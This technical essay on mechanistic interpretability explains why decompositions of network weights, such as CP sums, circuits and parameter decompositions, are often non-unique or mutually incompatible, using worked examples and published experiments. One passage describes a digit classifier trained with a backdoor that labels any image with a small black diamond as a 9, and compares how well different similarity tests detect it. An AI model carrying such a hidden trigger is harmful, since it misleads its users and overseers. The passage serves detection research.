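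The same thing can happen in a bilinear layer with two outputs, y₁ = 2x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₁². Two tied units, x₁² and (x₁ + hx₂)², match the second output exactly and approximate the first by ((x₁ + hx₂)² − x₁²)/h. The approximation improves as h shrinks, but the output weights grow without limit. An exact match requires three tied units, so no two-unit approximation is the best one. Arefin and colleagues prove that a best approximation always exists when the layer has a single output, whether the bilinear units are tied or untied.

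De Silva and Lim explain why large terms are unavoidable. If all the terms stayed bounded while the sum approached its limit, the factors would converge along a subsequence of the approximations, and the limit would be an exact sum of the same number of terms, which it is not. So at least one term must grow without bound, and a second must grow with it to cancel it. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven add that κ also grows without bound here, which makes it a useful warning sign.

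Three-way tensors without a best two-term approximation fill a set of positive volume at every size from 2 × 2 × 2 upwards, so a random tensor has a positive probability of being one. Every real 2 × 2 × 2 tensor of rank three lacks a best two-term approximation, including the two-slice example once an error of opposite signs makes its eigenvalues complex. The tensor x²y has no best two-term approximation under any norm or any other continuous measure of closeness.

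Approximation in the Tucker and tensor-train formats doesn't have this problem, as Borsoi and colleagues note.

Arefin and colleagues prove that limiting the size of the terms makes a best approximation exist again, but that approximation depends on the limit. For x²y, they construct a sequence of fits in which doubling the size of the terms divides the squared error by 16, so a looser penalty gives a smaller h and different factors. The analyst's penalty therefore partly determines the terms, as orthogonality does in an SVD.

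### Experiments with cancelling terms

Arefin and colleagues tested these predictions by fitting sums with different numbers of terms to x²y. For each number of terms, they computed 27 candidate fits, some with a penalty on the size of each term (the product of its factors' lengths). An untied unit in this experiment computes (u · x)²(v · x), so a single one can match x²y exactly.

| Kind of unit | Number of units | Relative squared error | Largest term | Condition number |
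|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| Tied | 1 | 0.56 | 0.385 | 1.5 |
| Tied | 2 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² | 83.2 | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
| Tied | 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.471 | not informative |

With two tied units, the error is tiny, but each large term is about 144 times the size of x²y itself. The numbers match a more balanced version of the formula,

((x + hy)³ − (x − hy)³) / (6h) = x²y + h²y³/3,

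with h = 0.002. For this h, the two factors are only about a quarter of a degree apart.

With three tied units, the fit is exact and the terms are small, but they are not unique. For every t other than zero,

x²y = ((x + ty)³ − (x − ty)³ − 2t³y³) / (6t).

No number of tied units gives x²y a decomposition that is both exact and unique. One unit fits it badly, two can only approach it using terms that cancel, and three or more can fit it exactly in infinitely many ways. The decomposition into a single untied unit is unique because x²y has only one factorization of the required form.

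The second target, x₁²x₂ + x₃²x₄, has border rank four and needs six tied units for an exact match. With only two tied units, the best fit used both for one of the two products and neither for the other. Its relative squared error was 0.50, and its largest term had size 47. Another candidate had an error within 2 percent of that, but its largest term had size only 2.3. We can therefore tell little from the error alone about whether the terms nearly cancel.

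We know less about how often this happens in trained networks. In one test, Arefin and colleagues fitted a layer of twelve tied SwiGLU units to a trained layer of eight untied ones while gradually relaxing a penalty on the weights. The best run reached a relative error of 0.0003, with a squared weight norm about five times its initial value, and they saw no sign of divergence. The clear cases of cancellation come from polynomials chosen to produce it. They show that an optimizer will find cancelling terms where these improve the fit, but we can't tell from them how many real layers could be fitted better this way.

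### Adding a term can change the others

When the SVD is used to approximate a matrix, the best approximation with k + 1 terms keeps the k terms of the previous best approximation and adds one. An analyst who has interpreted the first ten terms can therefore add an eleventh without reinterpreting them. Bhaskara and colleagues point out that tensors don't have this property, since the best single term need not appear in the best two-term approximation.

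For example, let a and b be unit vectors 60 degrees apart, and let

T = a ⊗ a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b ⊗ b.

The best single term points halfway between a and b, 30 degrees from each, and accounts for 75 percent of the squared size of T. The best pair of terms is a and b, which fits T exactly and is unique by Kruskal's theorem, and neither term points in the halfway direction. Fitting the best single term, subtracting it and fitting another to the remainder therefore cannot recover this pair.

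The best single-term approximation of the matrix a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b also uses the direction halfway between a and b. The two-term SVD keeps that term and adds one in the perpendicular direction. The first SVD term therefore stays the same when the number of terms changes, but its direction is neither a nor b.

With x²y, the CP terms change even more as the number of terms increases. The best single cube has a factor 35 degrees from the x axis, the two cancelling cubes lie almost on the axis, and the exact three-term sums include a cube of y alone. A description of the terms in one fit would not apply to the next. This problem doesn't arise if the factors in every mode are perpendicular, because the largest term is then the best single term. But there is no general reason to expect the hidden units of a trained layer to have perpendicular factors.

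### Choosing the number of terms

The most common way to choose the number of terms is to plot the error against it and stop where the curve flattens. For x²y with tied units, the relative squared error falls from 0.56 with one term to about 10⁻¹¹ with two. An analyst would therefore stop at two terms, even though the terms in that decomposition can't be interpreted separately.

Core consistency, which Rasmus Bro and Henk Kiers introduced in 2003, checks the form of the model as well as its error. The analyst fits a CP decomposition with R terms, keeps its factor matrices and computes the Tucker core G that fits the tensor best with them. If the CP form is right, G should have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is

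100 × (1 − D/R),

where D is the sum of the squared differences between G and this ideal core. A score near 100 supports the chosen number of terms, and a score near zero or below suggests that there are too many.

For the balanced two-term fit to x²y, every entry of G differs from the ideal by 0.25 in absolute value, however small h is. G has eight entries, so D is 0.5 and the score is 75. This score is imperfect, but it gives little warning that the two terms nearly cancel. The diagnostic also requires linearly independent factors in every mode, because otherwise many different cores fit equally well, so it can't assess a sum of 3,072 terms for a layer with 768 inputs.

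A split-half check fits the decomposition separately to two halves of the data and compares the terms. Terms that reflect real structure should appear in both fits, unlike terms that fit noise. This works for tensors computed from activations, but a weight tensor has no data samples to split. An analyst can instead repeat the fit after adding small errors to the weights.

### Local optima

Even where a best approximation exists, a program may not find it. Borsoi and colleagues note that people usually compute CP decompositions by local optimization, such as adjusting one factor matrix at a time while holding the others fixed. This never increases the error, but it can stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit even though a better fit exists.

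Arefin and colleagues measured how often this happens by building targets from three known units and fitting three units to them from 60 random starting points. For cubic polynomials, 80 percent of the runs with untied units found an exact solution, compared with 33 percent for tied units. For untied units of degree five, none of the 60 runs found one. The best run had a relative squared error of 0.000017, whereas the known solution was exact to the computer's precision. Fitting four units instead of three gave one success in 60 runs, and fitting five gave none.

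The most instructive case is x₁³x₂ + x₃³x₄, which two untied units can match exactly. Eight runs from different starting points all ended with an error of 0.25. If an analyst had stopped there, the agreement would have looked like strong evidence that two units can't do better. In a set of 40 runs, ten found the exact solution, but the median error was still 0.25.

Algorithms with guarantees exist, but they are slow. Bhaskara and colleagues' algorithm finds a sum of R terms whose error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest achievable with bounded factors. Its running time grows exponentially with R², so it is impractical for 50 terms.

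A run that stops early gives a worse fit, so the analyst can discard it for a better one. Two runs with different terms and nearly the same error are harder to interpret. A large condition number may have allowed a small difference in fit to produce a large difference in terms, or the runs may have found separate solutions. To distinguish these cases, the analyst can start a new fit from a mixture of the two. If the error stays low along the whole path from one solution to the other, they belong to a continuous family. A rise in between suggests separate solutions, although a curved path could still connect them.

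### Checks to expect beside an approximate decomposition

A reader should be able to find at least the following next to the terms:

- **Error and term sizes.** Terms much larger than the tensor itself must be cancelling one another. At the other extreme, deleting a term that is no larger than the error of a least-squares fit raises that error by a factor of at most 1.4, so the fit gives little support for such a term.
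- **The condition number times twice the error.** If the product is as large as the terms, other sums with the same error could have very different terms.
- **Neighbouring numbers of terms.** The fits with one term fewer and one term more show which terms survive the change.
- **All the restarts.** The number of runs and the spread of their errors matter, as does the agreement between the terms of the best few runs after matching them in every mode.
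- **Refits after a disturbance.** Random noise is a lenient test. For 50 terms of a 768 × 768 × 768 tensor, only about 1.6 percent of the noise, measured by size, lies in directions that small changes to the terms can follow. The singular vector that belongs to the smallest singular value of U gives a much more demanding direction.

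## How can equally faithful decompositions give incompatible accounts of a network?

Decompositions that only approximate a network can have different terms because each allows some error. But two decompositions can also have the same number of terms, match the network exactly on every possible input, and still divide its computation in ways that can't both be right.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but posit different computations. The computations can differ in the algorithm or in the part of the network that runs it. They contrast this with explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that several explanations can coexist because they answer different questions or leave out different details.

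A low-rank explanation might reproduce a layer's outputs with a sum of three rank-one terms. Two such sums give the same account if they differ only in the order of their terms and the scaling of the factors within each term. A description that treats all three terms as one block is less detailed than the sum, but both can be right. Two sums with different terms are incompatible if each is meant to list the products that the network computes, but not if they are used only as formulas for the output.

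### Complex multiplication with three products

A complex number a + ib is a pair of real numbers, a and b, with the rule that i² = −1. The product of two complex numbers is

(a + ib)(c + id) = (ac − bd) + i(ad + bc).

Computing it this way takes four real multiplications, but three are enough. The table gives three ways to choose those three, with the products labelled P₁, P₂ and P₃ in the order listed.

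| Set | Products | Real part | Imaginary part | Values for (2 + i)(1 + 3i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c(a + b), a(d − c), b(c + d) | P₁ − P₃ | P₁ + P₂ | 3, 4, 4 |
| 2 | ac, bd, (a + b)(c + d) | P₁ − P₂ | P₃ − P₁ − P₂ | 2, 3, 12 |
| 3 | bc, ad, (a − b)(c + d) | P₃ + P₁ − P₂ | P₁ + P₂ | 1, 6, 4 |

All three sets give −1 + 7i in the last column, and multiplying out the brackets shows that they agree for all other numbers. Each product is a weighted sum of a and b times a weighted sum of c and d, so it could be a hidden unit of a bilinear layer, and it contributes one rank-one term to a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor. No two of the sets share a term.

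The sets also lead to opposite predictions about the effect of deleting a unit. Deleting the third product spoils only the imaginary part in set 2 and only the real part in set 3. An analyst with set 2 would conclude that the layer has a special unit for the imaginary part, and an analyst with set 3 would conclude that it has one for the real part.

None of the sets has more products than necessary, because two real products are never enough. Apart from the sign of d, the tensor here is the earlier one whose slices are the identity matrix and a rotation by 90 degrees, which has no decomposition into two real terms.

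Counting dimensions shows how much freedom there is. Leaving scale aside, each term has four free parameters, so three terms have 12. They have to match the eight entries of the tensor, which gives eight equations. These equations are independent near each of the sets in the table, so each set belongs to a continuous family with 12 − 8 = 4 dimensions. (Kruskal's theorem doesn't apply, since the k-ranks add up to 6 and three terms require 8.)

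One way to move through this family is to multiply one of the inputs by a complex number of length one and divide the result by the same number. For example, multiplying a + ib by i gives −b + ia. Applying set 2 to this number and dividing the result by i gives set 3, up to signs. Any other complex number of length one would also work.

If complex factors are allowed, two products are enough:

(a + ib)(c + id) and (a − ib)(c − id).

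Half their sum is the real part, and their difference divided by 2i is the imaginary part. This is the tensor's unique decomposition into two complex terms.

Neither of these two terms is real, so a unit in an ordinary network, which holds a real number, can't hold either one. The terms are also complex conjugates, so the value of one determines the value of the other, and a network with real weights can't contain one without the other. Uniqueness over the complex numbers therefore identifies the pair, whose sum is the whole multiplication, but not how a layer with real units divides that multiplication.

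### Networks that add with cosines and sines

Some networks use this operation to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a single bilinear layer on this task, which had a known solution based on waves. The layer's accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect partway through training, but the frequencies of its waves settled only near the end.

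The method represents x by the pair cos θx and sin θx, a point on a circle, where θ = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. It represents y in the same way. Multiplying these pairs as complex numbers adds their angles, which gives the pair cos θ(x + y) and sin θ(x + y). Increasing x by p adds k full turns, so numbers that differ by a multiple of p give the same point. The score for a possible answer z is cos θ(x + y − z), which is largest when z is correct. Adding the scores for several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out more clearly.

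If a layer reads x in one input mode and y in the other, its block for one frequency is a complex multiplication, so the block needs three real terms. Write X, Y and Z for θx, θy and θz. For any angles α and β,

cos(X + Y − Z) = 4/3 Σ cos(X − α − φ) cos(Y − β − φ) cos(Z − α − β − 2φ),

where the sum runs over φ = 0°, 120° and 240°. The identity follows from writing each product of three cosines as a sum of four single cosines. One of these is cos(X + Y − Z) in every term, and the others cancel because they are spaced evenly around the circle.

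Each term is a unit that multiplies a wave in x by a wave in y. The angles α and β shift these waves, which changes the numbers each unit responds to most strongly but doesn't change the sum. A penalty on the weights can't determine the angles, because shifting a wave doesn't change its size. For every α and β, the sizes of the three terms add up to 4, the smallest total possible for a real decomposition. The total for each set in the table is about 4.8, so choosing the smallest total would exclude those sets but still leave infinitely many others.

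All exact three-term decompositions of the block have the same frequency, because every factor must be a wave of frequency k. The blocks are also unique when a layer uses several frequencies. Over the complex numbers, the factors for all the frequencies together are linearly independent in every mode, so by the eigenvalue argument, each pair of terms is unique, and so is each block. An analyst can therefore identify the frequencies from the function alone, but needs further evidence to claim that one part of the network multiplies cos θx by cos θy.

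A trained layer may contain that evidence, since an analyst can read the weights of its hidden units. But a layer might use 20 units for one frequency. The three-term accounts would then all summarize those units, and their terms might not match any single unit.

### Why a test of equality can't choose

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed tensor similarity, a measure for comparing polynomial networks, such as those built from bilinear layers. It is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' symmetrized tensors. The experiments use a version that weights the tensor entries so that the result also measures how well the networks' outputs agree on average over Gaussian inputs. The calculation uses only the networks' weights, and for deep networks it proceeds layer by layer to avoid building a very large tensor.

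The similarity is 1 exactly when the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor. This makes it a very strict test of a decomposition's faithfulness, because a decomposition can't pass by fitting only a sample of inputs.

For the same reason, we can't use the test to choose between two exact decompositions. A layer built from set 1 and a layer built from set 2 have a tensor similarity of exactly 1. If we instead list all the weights of each layer in the order of the table and compare the lists directly, the cosine is only 5/13, or about 0.38. The cosine reflects the difference between the sets, but it would also change if we merely reordered the units.

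Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues intended the measure to ignore how a network distributes a mechanism over its units. They also say it verifies that two networks have the same internal logic. This is true if "logic" means the function but, as the two layers show, not if it means the intermediate products. Any other measure that depends only on the function would have the same limitation.

### Accounts that agree only on the data

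Most explanations don't meet such a strict standard of faithfulness, because analysts test them on a limited set of inputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues showed what such tests can miss by training a bilinear classifier of house-number digits to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. It did so for 96 percent of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on normal test images stayed at 81 percent. They then measured how much more similar two versions of the network were when both came from the same side of this change than when they came from opposite sides. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a difference of only 0.09. Comparing them on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but that test requires knowing about the diamond. Tensor similarity, which they computed without any images, gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9.

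Limited data can also make the factors ambiguous in the one case that has been safe so far, a single rank-one term. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, study models that predict a quantity with sums of products, where each factor is a function of one input variable. In their example, the data cover only two squares: either x₁ and x₂ are both negative, or both are positive. Suppose the correct prediction is 1 in both squares. A table of predictions, with a row for each sign of x₁ and a column for each sign of x₂, then looks like this:

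| | x₂ negative | x₂ positive |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ negative | 1 | t |
| x₁ positive | 1/t | 1 |

The data determine only the two entries on the diagonal. The table has rank one for any nonzero t, so every such t gives a single product g₁(x₁)g₂(x₂) that fits the data perfectly. With t = 1, neither variable has any effect. If x₂ stays the same, making x₁ negative multiplies the prediction by ten when t = 10, divides it by ten when t = 0.1, and reverses its sign when t = −1. These accounts of the effect of x₁ are incompatible, and choosing between them would require data from the two empty squares.

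Liu and Hiabu require all the factors to be positive, which rules out negative values of t but allows every positive one. Their method fits several models to resampled data and averages the factors, so different choices of t could distort the average. To prevent this, it takes one fit near the centre as a reference and discards fits that differ too much from it. This makes the result more stable, but only by choosing one of several equally good answers, as the SVD does by requiring orthogonal factors. Noise adds another ambiguity because different products can have practically the same prediction error. In one case, the resampled fits settled into two distinct forms. Liu and Hiabu advise against treating the factors as uniquely recoverable.

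The same problem arises inside a network if two features, x₁ and x₂, are never both nonzero in the analyst's sample. Their product x₁x₂ is then always zero, so an account with a unit for x₁x₂ and an account without one fit the sample equally well, although they predict different outputs for an input that combines the two features.

How well a simple approximation matches a network can depend on the range of the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict house prices in middle-income Californian districts and fitted a linear formula to its outputs. The formula explained about 65 percent of the variance in the network's outputs for those districts but only 29 percent for the poorest tenth of districts.

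### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The examples so far concern sums of products. Experiments on circuits, the subnetworks that researchers isolate to explain a behaviour, provide evidence of the same kind of conflict. Méloux and colleagues trained a network on XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three units each, so it is small enough to search almost exhaustively.

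They listed every subnetwork, ran each one on its own, and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to interpret each unit in these subnetworks as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value can be read from the unit's activation. Counting interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as the same, each subnetwork had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

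They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that build XOR out of simpler gates and looking for units that could hold the intermediate values. They tested each match with an interchange intervention, which means they replaced the units' activation with their activation on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network that passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

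Méloux and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on various logic gates. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first approach, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one placement under the second. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Similarly, adding a second output to a bilinear layer can determine a pair of squares that a single output leaves ambiguous.

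These counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger networks. A logic gate has only four input combinations, so an interpretation has to be right at only four points, apart from some added noise. Some of the 85 subnetworks may also differ only in whether they include an unneeded unit. A less artificial test used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its final layers, with three units each, contained 3,209 valid subnetworks when tested on activations from real images. Having more than four inputs therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity, although these layers are still tiny.

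### Two pathways and the right intervention

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a network that has two internal units, A and B. The input X is 0 or 1, and both units copy it. The output is 1 if at least one unit is 1, so either unit would be enough by itself.

Suppose an analyst tests a circuit by setting every unit outside it to zero and comparing its output with the full network's. The circuits with only A, only B, and both all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both but doesn't decide between A and B. No other general preference can decide between them, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

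Interventions inside the network can distinguish these circuits. If X is 0 and the analyst sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B ignores A and predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. The smallest circuits, with one unit each, therefore match the network on every ordinary input but not under every intervention.

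Adding a test never enlarges the set of exact explanations, but it shrinks the set only if some of those explanations fail the test. Changing a, b, c or d cannot distinguish the three sets of products, because they agree for all values of these numbers. If the layer has three hidden units, an analyst could instead set one of them to zero and see which parts of the output change. In the two-pathway example, we know in advance which interventions will work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding such interventions in a large network is an open problem, especially if a backup pathway operates only in some contexts.

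Interchange interventions also don't always single out one explanation, since many placements passed all of them in the XOR network. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and to justify every component it leaves out. This would exclude a circuit that ignores a working backup, but it wouldn't help choose between two exact decompositions of a function, because neither leaves anything out.

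### How much depends on the analyst's choices

An analyst usually computes one circuit with one set of options. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied these options systematically to see how much the conclusion would change. The question matters legally because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document those systems' general logic.

Mahale studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. The study varied seven choices, including how to find important connections, how to disable the others and how to measure success. Every option came from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the circuit is spread. Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

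Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the combinations, described a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 percent, described a sparse circuit in the late layers. The measure of success was the most influential choice, but agreeing on a single measure would reduce the disagreement only to 59.4 percent. The random seed, which determined the test sentences, made almost no difference.

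Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement rate was 27.1 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for random circuits of the same sizes. The circuits therefore carry some information about location, but a second analyst would still often name different layers.

It is less clear that these circuits are equally faithful explanations. The median pair shared only 4 percent of its connections, and the sentences on which circuits succeeded agreed little more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mahale takes this as evidence against the objection that the circuits are interchangeable versions of one mechanism. But it also suggests that many of them don't reproduce the network's behaviour well. About a third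 of the combinations gave circuits with only ten of the network's 32,491 connections. Average accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 percent depending on circuit size, and circuits at the low end hardly explain the behaviour.

So Mahale's study is good evidence that defensible choices lead to contradictory reports, but weaker evidence that several contradictory reports are all faithful. The XOR experiment and the three sets of products show the second point more directly. Mahale's result also comes from one model and one task, and a planned replication on a second model had not been run at the time of the preprint.

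### Treating equivalent accounts as one

One reply is to report every explanation that passes the test instead of picking one arbitrarily. In the two-pathway network, an analyst who hasn't intervened on A and B should say that either pathway is enough and that the evidence doesn't show which one the network uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this in general, and it is easy to do for a low-rank decomposition if the analyst knows how the decomposition can vary and still pass. For modular addition, the analyst would report the frequency and add that α and β are arbitrary.

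This works less well if the accounts have little in common. A list of 45,500 interpretations doesn't help anyone understand a network with six hidden units, so the analyst needs a way to group them.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method uses this idea to test whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying it. It creates variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task, then checks whether a network's internal activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they are no closer, the two networks probably work in the same way. The score is near 1 in that case and near 0 if the networks are easy to tell apart.

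Sun and Toneva tested this on deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 transformers for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The method also separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on the task with two names, as expected, since earlier work had found different circuits in the two families. Scores within the families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them.

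These results make the idea of equivalent interpretations more precise, but the method compares networks and doesn't show which of two accounts of one network to prefer. It also requires knowing which components are unimportant. For GPT-2 and Pythia, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, so any ambiguity in those circuits could affect the scores.

Equivalence also depends on the level of description, as Sun and Toneva stress. Layers built from any of the three sets implement the interpretation "multiply two complex numbers". But if the interpretation includes the individual products, a layer built from set 1 doesn't implement set 2. The more general description resolves the conflict, but it no longer explains how the layer performs the multiplication.

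### Accepting several accounts

Another reply, the pragmatic view discussed by Méloux and colleagues, is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it helps people predict or control the network. Any of the three sets is enough to predict the output of a complex multiplication. The choice can matter for control, because an engineer who wants to disable the imaginary part by removing one hidden unit has to know which products the layer actually stores.

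*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic position, in which researchers are free to choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. But once they have chosen, which explanations fit best is a matter of fact, and there may be one or many. Researchers who believe that a network runs one true algorithm need uniqueness even more, because without it they can't identify that algorithm from the evidence.

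Simplicity is a natural criterion for narrowing the choice, but it often leaves more than one explanation. It doesn't distinguish A from B, or different values of α and β. Méloux and colleagues also found that it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They doubt that an explanation should be rejected in favor of a different one just because it has one more unit.

The situation has been compared to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Physicists use both without having to decide which one is true. The comparison fits two decompositions of a function, since both give the same output for every input. It fits less well for explanations of how a particular network computes the function, because an analyst can also inspect the network's weights and change its hidden units one at a time.

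## How can one test whether a unique term corresponds to something the network does?

A uniqueness theorem rules out alternative decompositions only within a stated class, and that class may not contain the structure that produced the object. If it doesn't, the decomposition is misspecified, and its terms can be unique without corresponding to anything in the network.

### A unique term that matches neither mechanism

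Suppose an engineer builds the matrix X with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) out of two mechanisms:

X = p ⊗ p + q ⊗ q, with p = (1.366, 0.366) and q = (0.366, 1.366).

An analyst who has only X and looks for its best one-term approximation will find the first SVD term, 3/2 (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1). This term is unique and accounts for 90 percent of the squared size of X, but its direction lies halfway between p and q, 30 degrees from each. The cosine of that angle is 0.87, so the term would count as a match for either mechanism in a study that treats directions with a cosine above 0.7 as the same. Adding the second SVD term makes the fit exact but leaves the first term unchanged.

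The engineer may have chosen p and q to suit the inputs the layer receives. Suppose these are only multiples of d₁ = (1.366, −0.366) and multiples of d₂ = (−0.366, 1.366). Since q · d₁ = 0 and p · d₂ = 0, each mechanism handles one kind of input and contributes nothing on the other. Deleting one mechanism's term therefore changes the layer's output on only one kind of input.

| Deleted term | Output for d₁ | Output for d₂ |
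|---|---|---|
| None | (2.37, 0.63) | (0.63, 2.37) |
| p ⊗ p | (0, 0) | (0.63, 2.37) |
| q ⊗ q | (2.37, 0.63) | (0, 0) |
| 3/2 (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 1) | (0.87, −0.87) | (−0.87, 0.87) |

These inputs also determine p and q. If each kind of input activates only one term of an exact two-term split, one input-side factor must be perpendicular to d₁ and the other to d₂. In two dimensions, this determines both factors up to scale, and X then determines the output-side factors. If the inputs had pointed along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same requirement would have given the eigenvectors, and the analyst's term would have been right. The matrix is the same in both cases, so choosing between the decompositions requires evidence about how the network uses it.

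### Uniqueness that comes from a convention

The SVD of X is unique because its factors must be orthogonal. Kruskal's theorem relies less on convention, since it doesn't restrict the angles or signs of the factors in competing decompositions, but it still assumes a preference for the fewest terms. An analyst can test how much a convention contributes by changing it while keeping the network fixed. If the terms change, the network alone did not determine them.

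The uniqueness theorem of Caicedo and colleagues depends heavily on such choices. Their method finds the curve for one input variable by setting all the others to a baseline value and running the network up to its last hidden layer. The resulting activations over a calibration set of inputs span a subspace of possible contributions. A run with only that variable at its baseline gives a reference subspace for the others. The method then projects the network's predictions onto the variable's subspace, parallel to the reference subspace, so anything in the reference subspace contributes nothing to the curve.

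Given the network, the calibration data and the baseline, the decomposition is unique if each variable's subspace shares only the zero vector with its reference subspace. If they share other vectors, a small penalty on the coefficients selects one solution.

Caicedo and colleagues argue that other methods give different answers because they define "contribution" differently, so the disagreement reflects the choice of method rather than any non-uniqueness within their own. They also defend their baseline of zero. If the inputs have mean zero, this baseline is the population average, and each curve shows what a variable contributes relative to its average value.

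This defence is sound for anyone who wants to know exactly that. But suppose a network computes x₁ + x₁x₂ with a single unit in its last hidden layer, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. With a baseline of 0, the method gives x₁ the curve g₁ = x₁. With a baseline of −1, isolating x₁ gives x₁ − x₁ = 0, so its curve is zero everywhere and the method assigns the whole prediction to the remainder for interactions. If −1 means that a symptom is absent, it is at least as natural a baseline as 0, a value no patient has. Both decompositions are unique, but only the first gives x₁ an effect of its own.

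The team's test with known curves doesn't address this problem. They trained networks on |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄), with a fifth variable that has no effect. Their curves scored 0.989 for agreement with the true ones, where 1 is perfect, while the established attribution methods KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients scored 0.966 and 0.922. The target is a sum of one-variable curves, so for a network that had learned it exactly, changing the baseline would only shift each curve by a constant, which the scoring removes. The result is good evidence for the method in a case where the convention is harmless.

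### What different tests can show

Researchers can build a network whose mechanisms they know and check whether a method recovers them. A failure counts heavily against the method. A success shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but the SVD would also pass if the known mechanisms happened to be perpendicular. Researchers need other evidence that the assumptions hold in a network whose mechanisms they didn't design.

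In such a network, an analyst can write down what should change and what should stay the same, then remove a single term or multiply it by a chosen factor. Removal without a prediction proves little, because subtracting almost any rank-one matrix from a weight matrix changes the output. Deleting the sum term from X removes 75 percent of the squared output on both kinds of input, so an analyst who asked only whether the term matters would have kept it in the explanation. The result counts against the term only if the analyst predicted an effect on one kind of input and none on the other.

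Rescaling a term can expose wrong predictions that removing it would miss. In a bilinear layer, a unit's contribution must change in exact proportion to the scaling factor. If a term plays no part on some input, neither halving nor removing it should change the output on that input.

Another test is to predict for which unseen inputs the network's output will depend on a given term, and how removing the term will change the output for those inputs. Predicting the outputs alone is not enough, because all exact decompositions predict the same outputs.

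### How parameter decomposition chooses its terms

Parameter decomposition is a good test case because it can write a weight matrix as a sum of more rank-one terms than the matrix's rank. This leaves even more freedom in choosing the terms than a minimal-length factorization does, so the training objective has to determine them.

A toy network in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* shows why a decomposition might use so many terms. The network compresses five input features into two units, so its weight matrix has two rows and five columns. The matrix can be written as a sum of two terms, one for each row, or five terms, one for each column. When an input contains a single feature, the network generally needs both row terms but only one column term. The objective favours the five-term sum because it counts the terms needed for each input rather than the total number of terms. If all five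 features were usually present together, it would favour the two-term sum.

The objective works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of terms u ⊗ v, and penalize the mean squared difference between the sum and the trained weights.
2. Give each term an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. A small auxiliary network predicts g from v · a, where a is the activation vector that the matrix receives.
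3. Draw a random number r between 0 and 1, and multiply the term by g + (1 − g)r. A term with g = 1 stays intact, while a term with g = 0 can end up anywhere between full strength and complete removal.
4. Run the network with all its terms rescaled in this way, and penalize any difference from the original output. Do the same with one layer rescaled at a time, which gives a less noisy signal.
5. Penalize the sum of gᵖ over all terms, for some positive power p.

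Without the last step, setting every g to 1 would be a perfect solution. Without the fourth, setting every g to 0 would be.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain why the random factors matter by describing a spurious decomposition. For each training input, it has a separate component that reproduces the network's output on that input and is marked as the only one needed there. One further component makes the sum equal the trained weights. This decomposition is exact, and it gives the right output on each training input when all the unneeded components are removed together. But it is only a lookup table of the training data. It fails when the unneeded components are added back in random combinations, because they interfere with the one in use.

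The objective can still fail to separate two mechanisms that write to the same direction a. They add up to a single rank-one term, since a ⊗ b₁ + a ⊗ b₂ = a ⊗ (b₁ + b₂), and if no input requires both, the five steps provide no basis for separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. Some terms took part in two unrelated computations, one when the term's response was positive and the other when it was negative.

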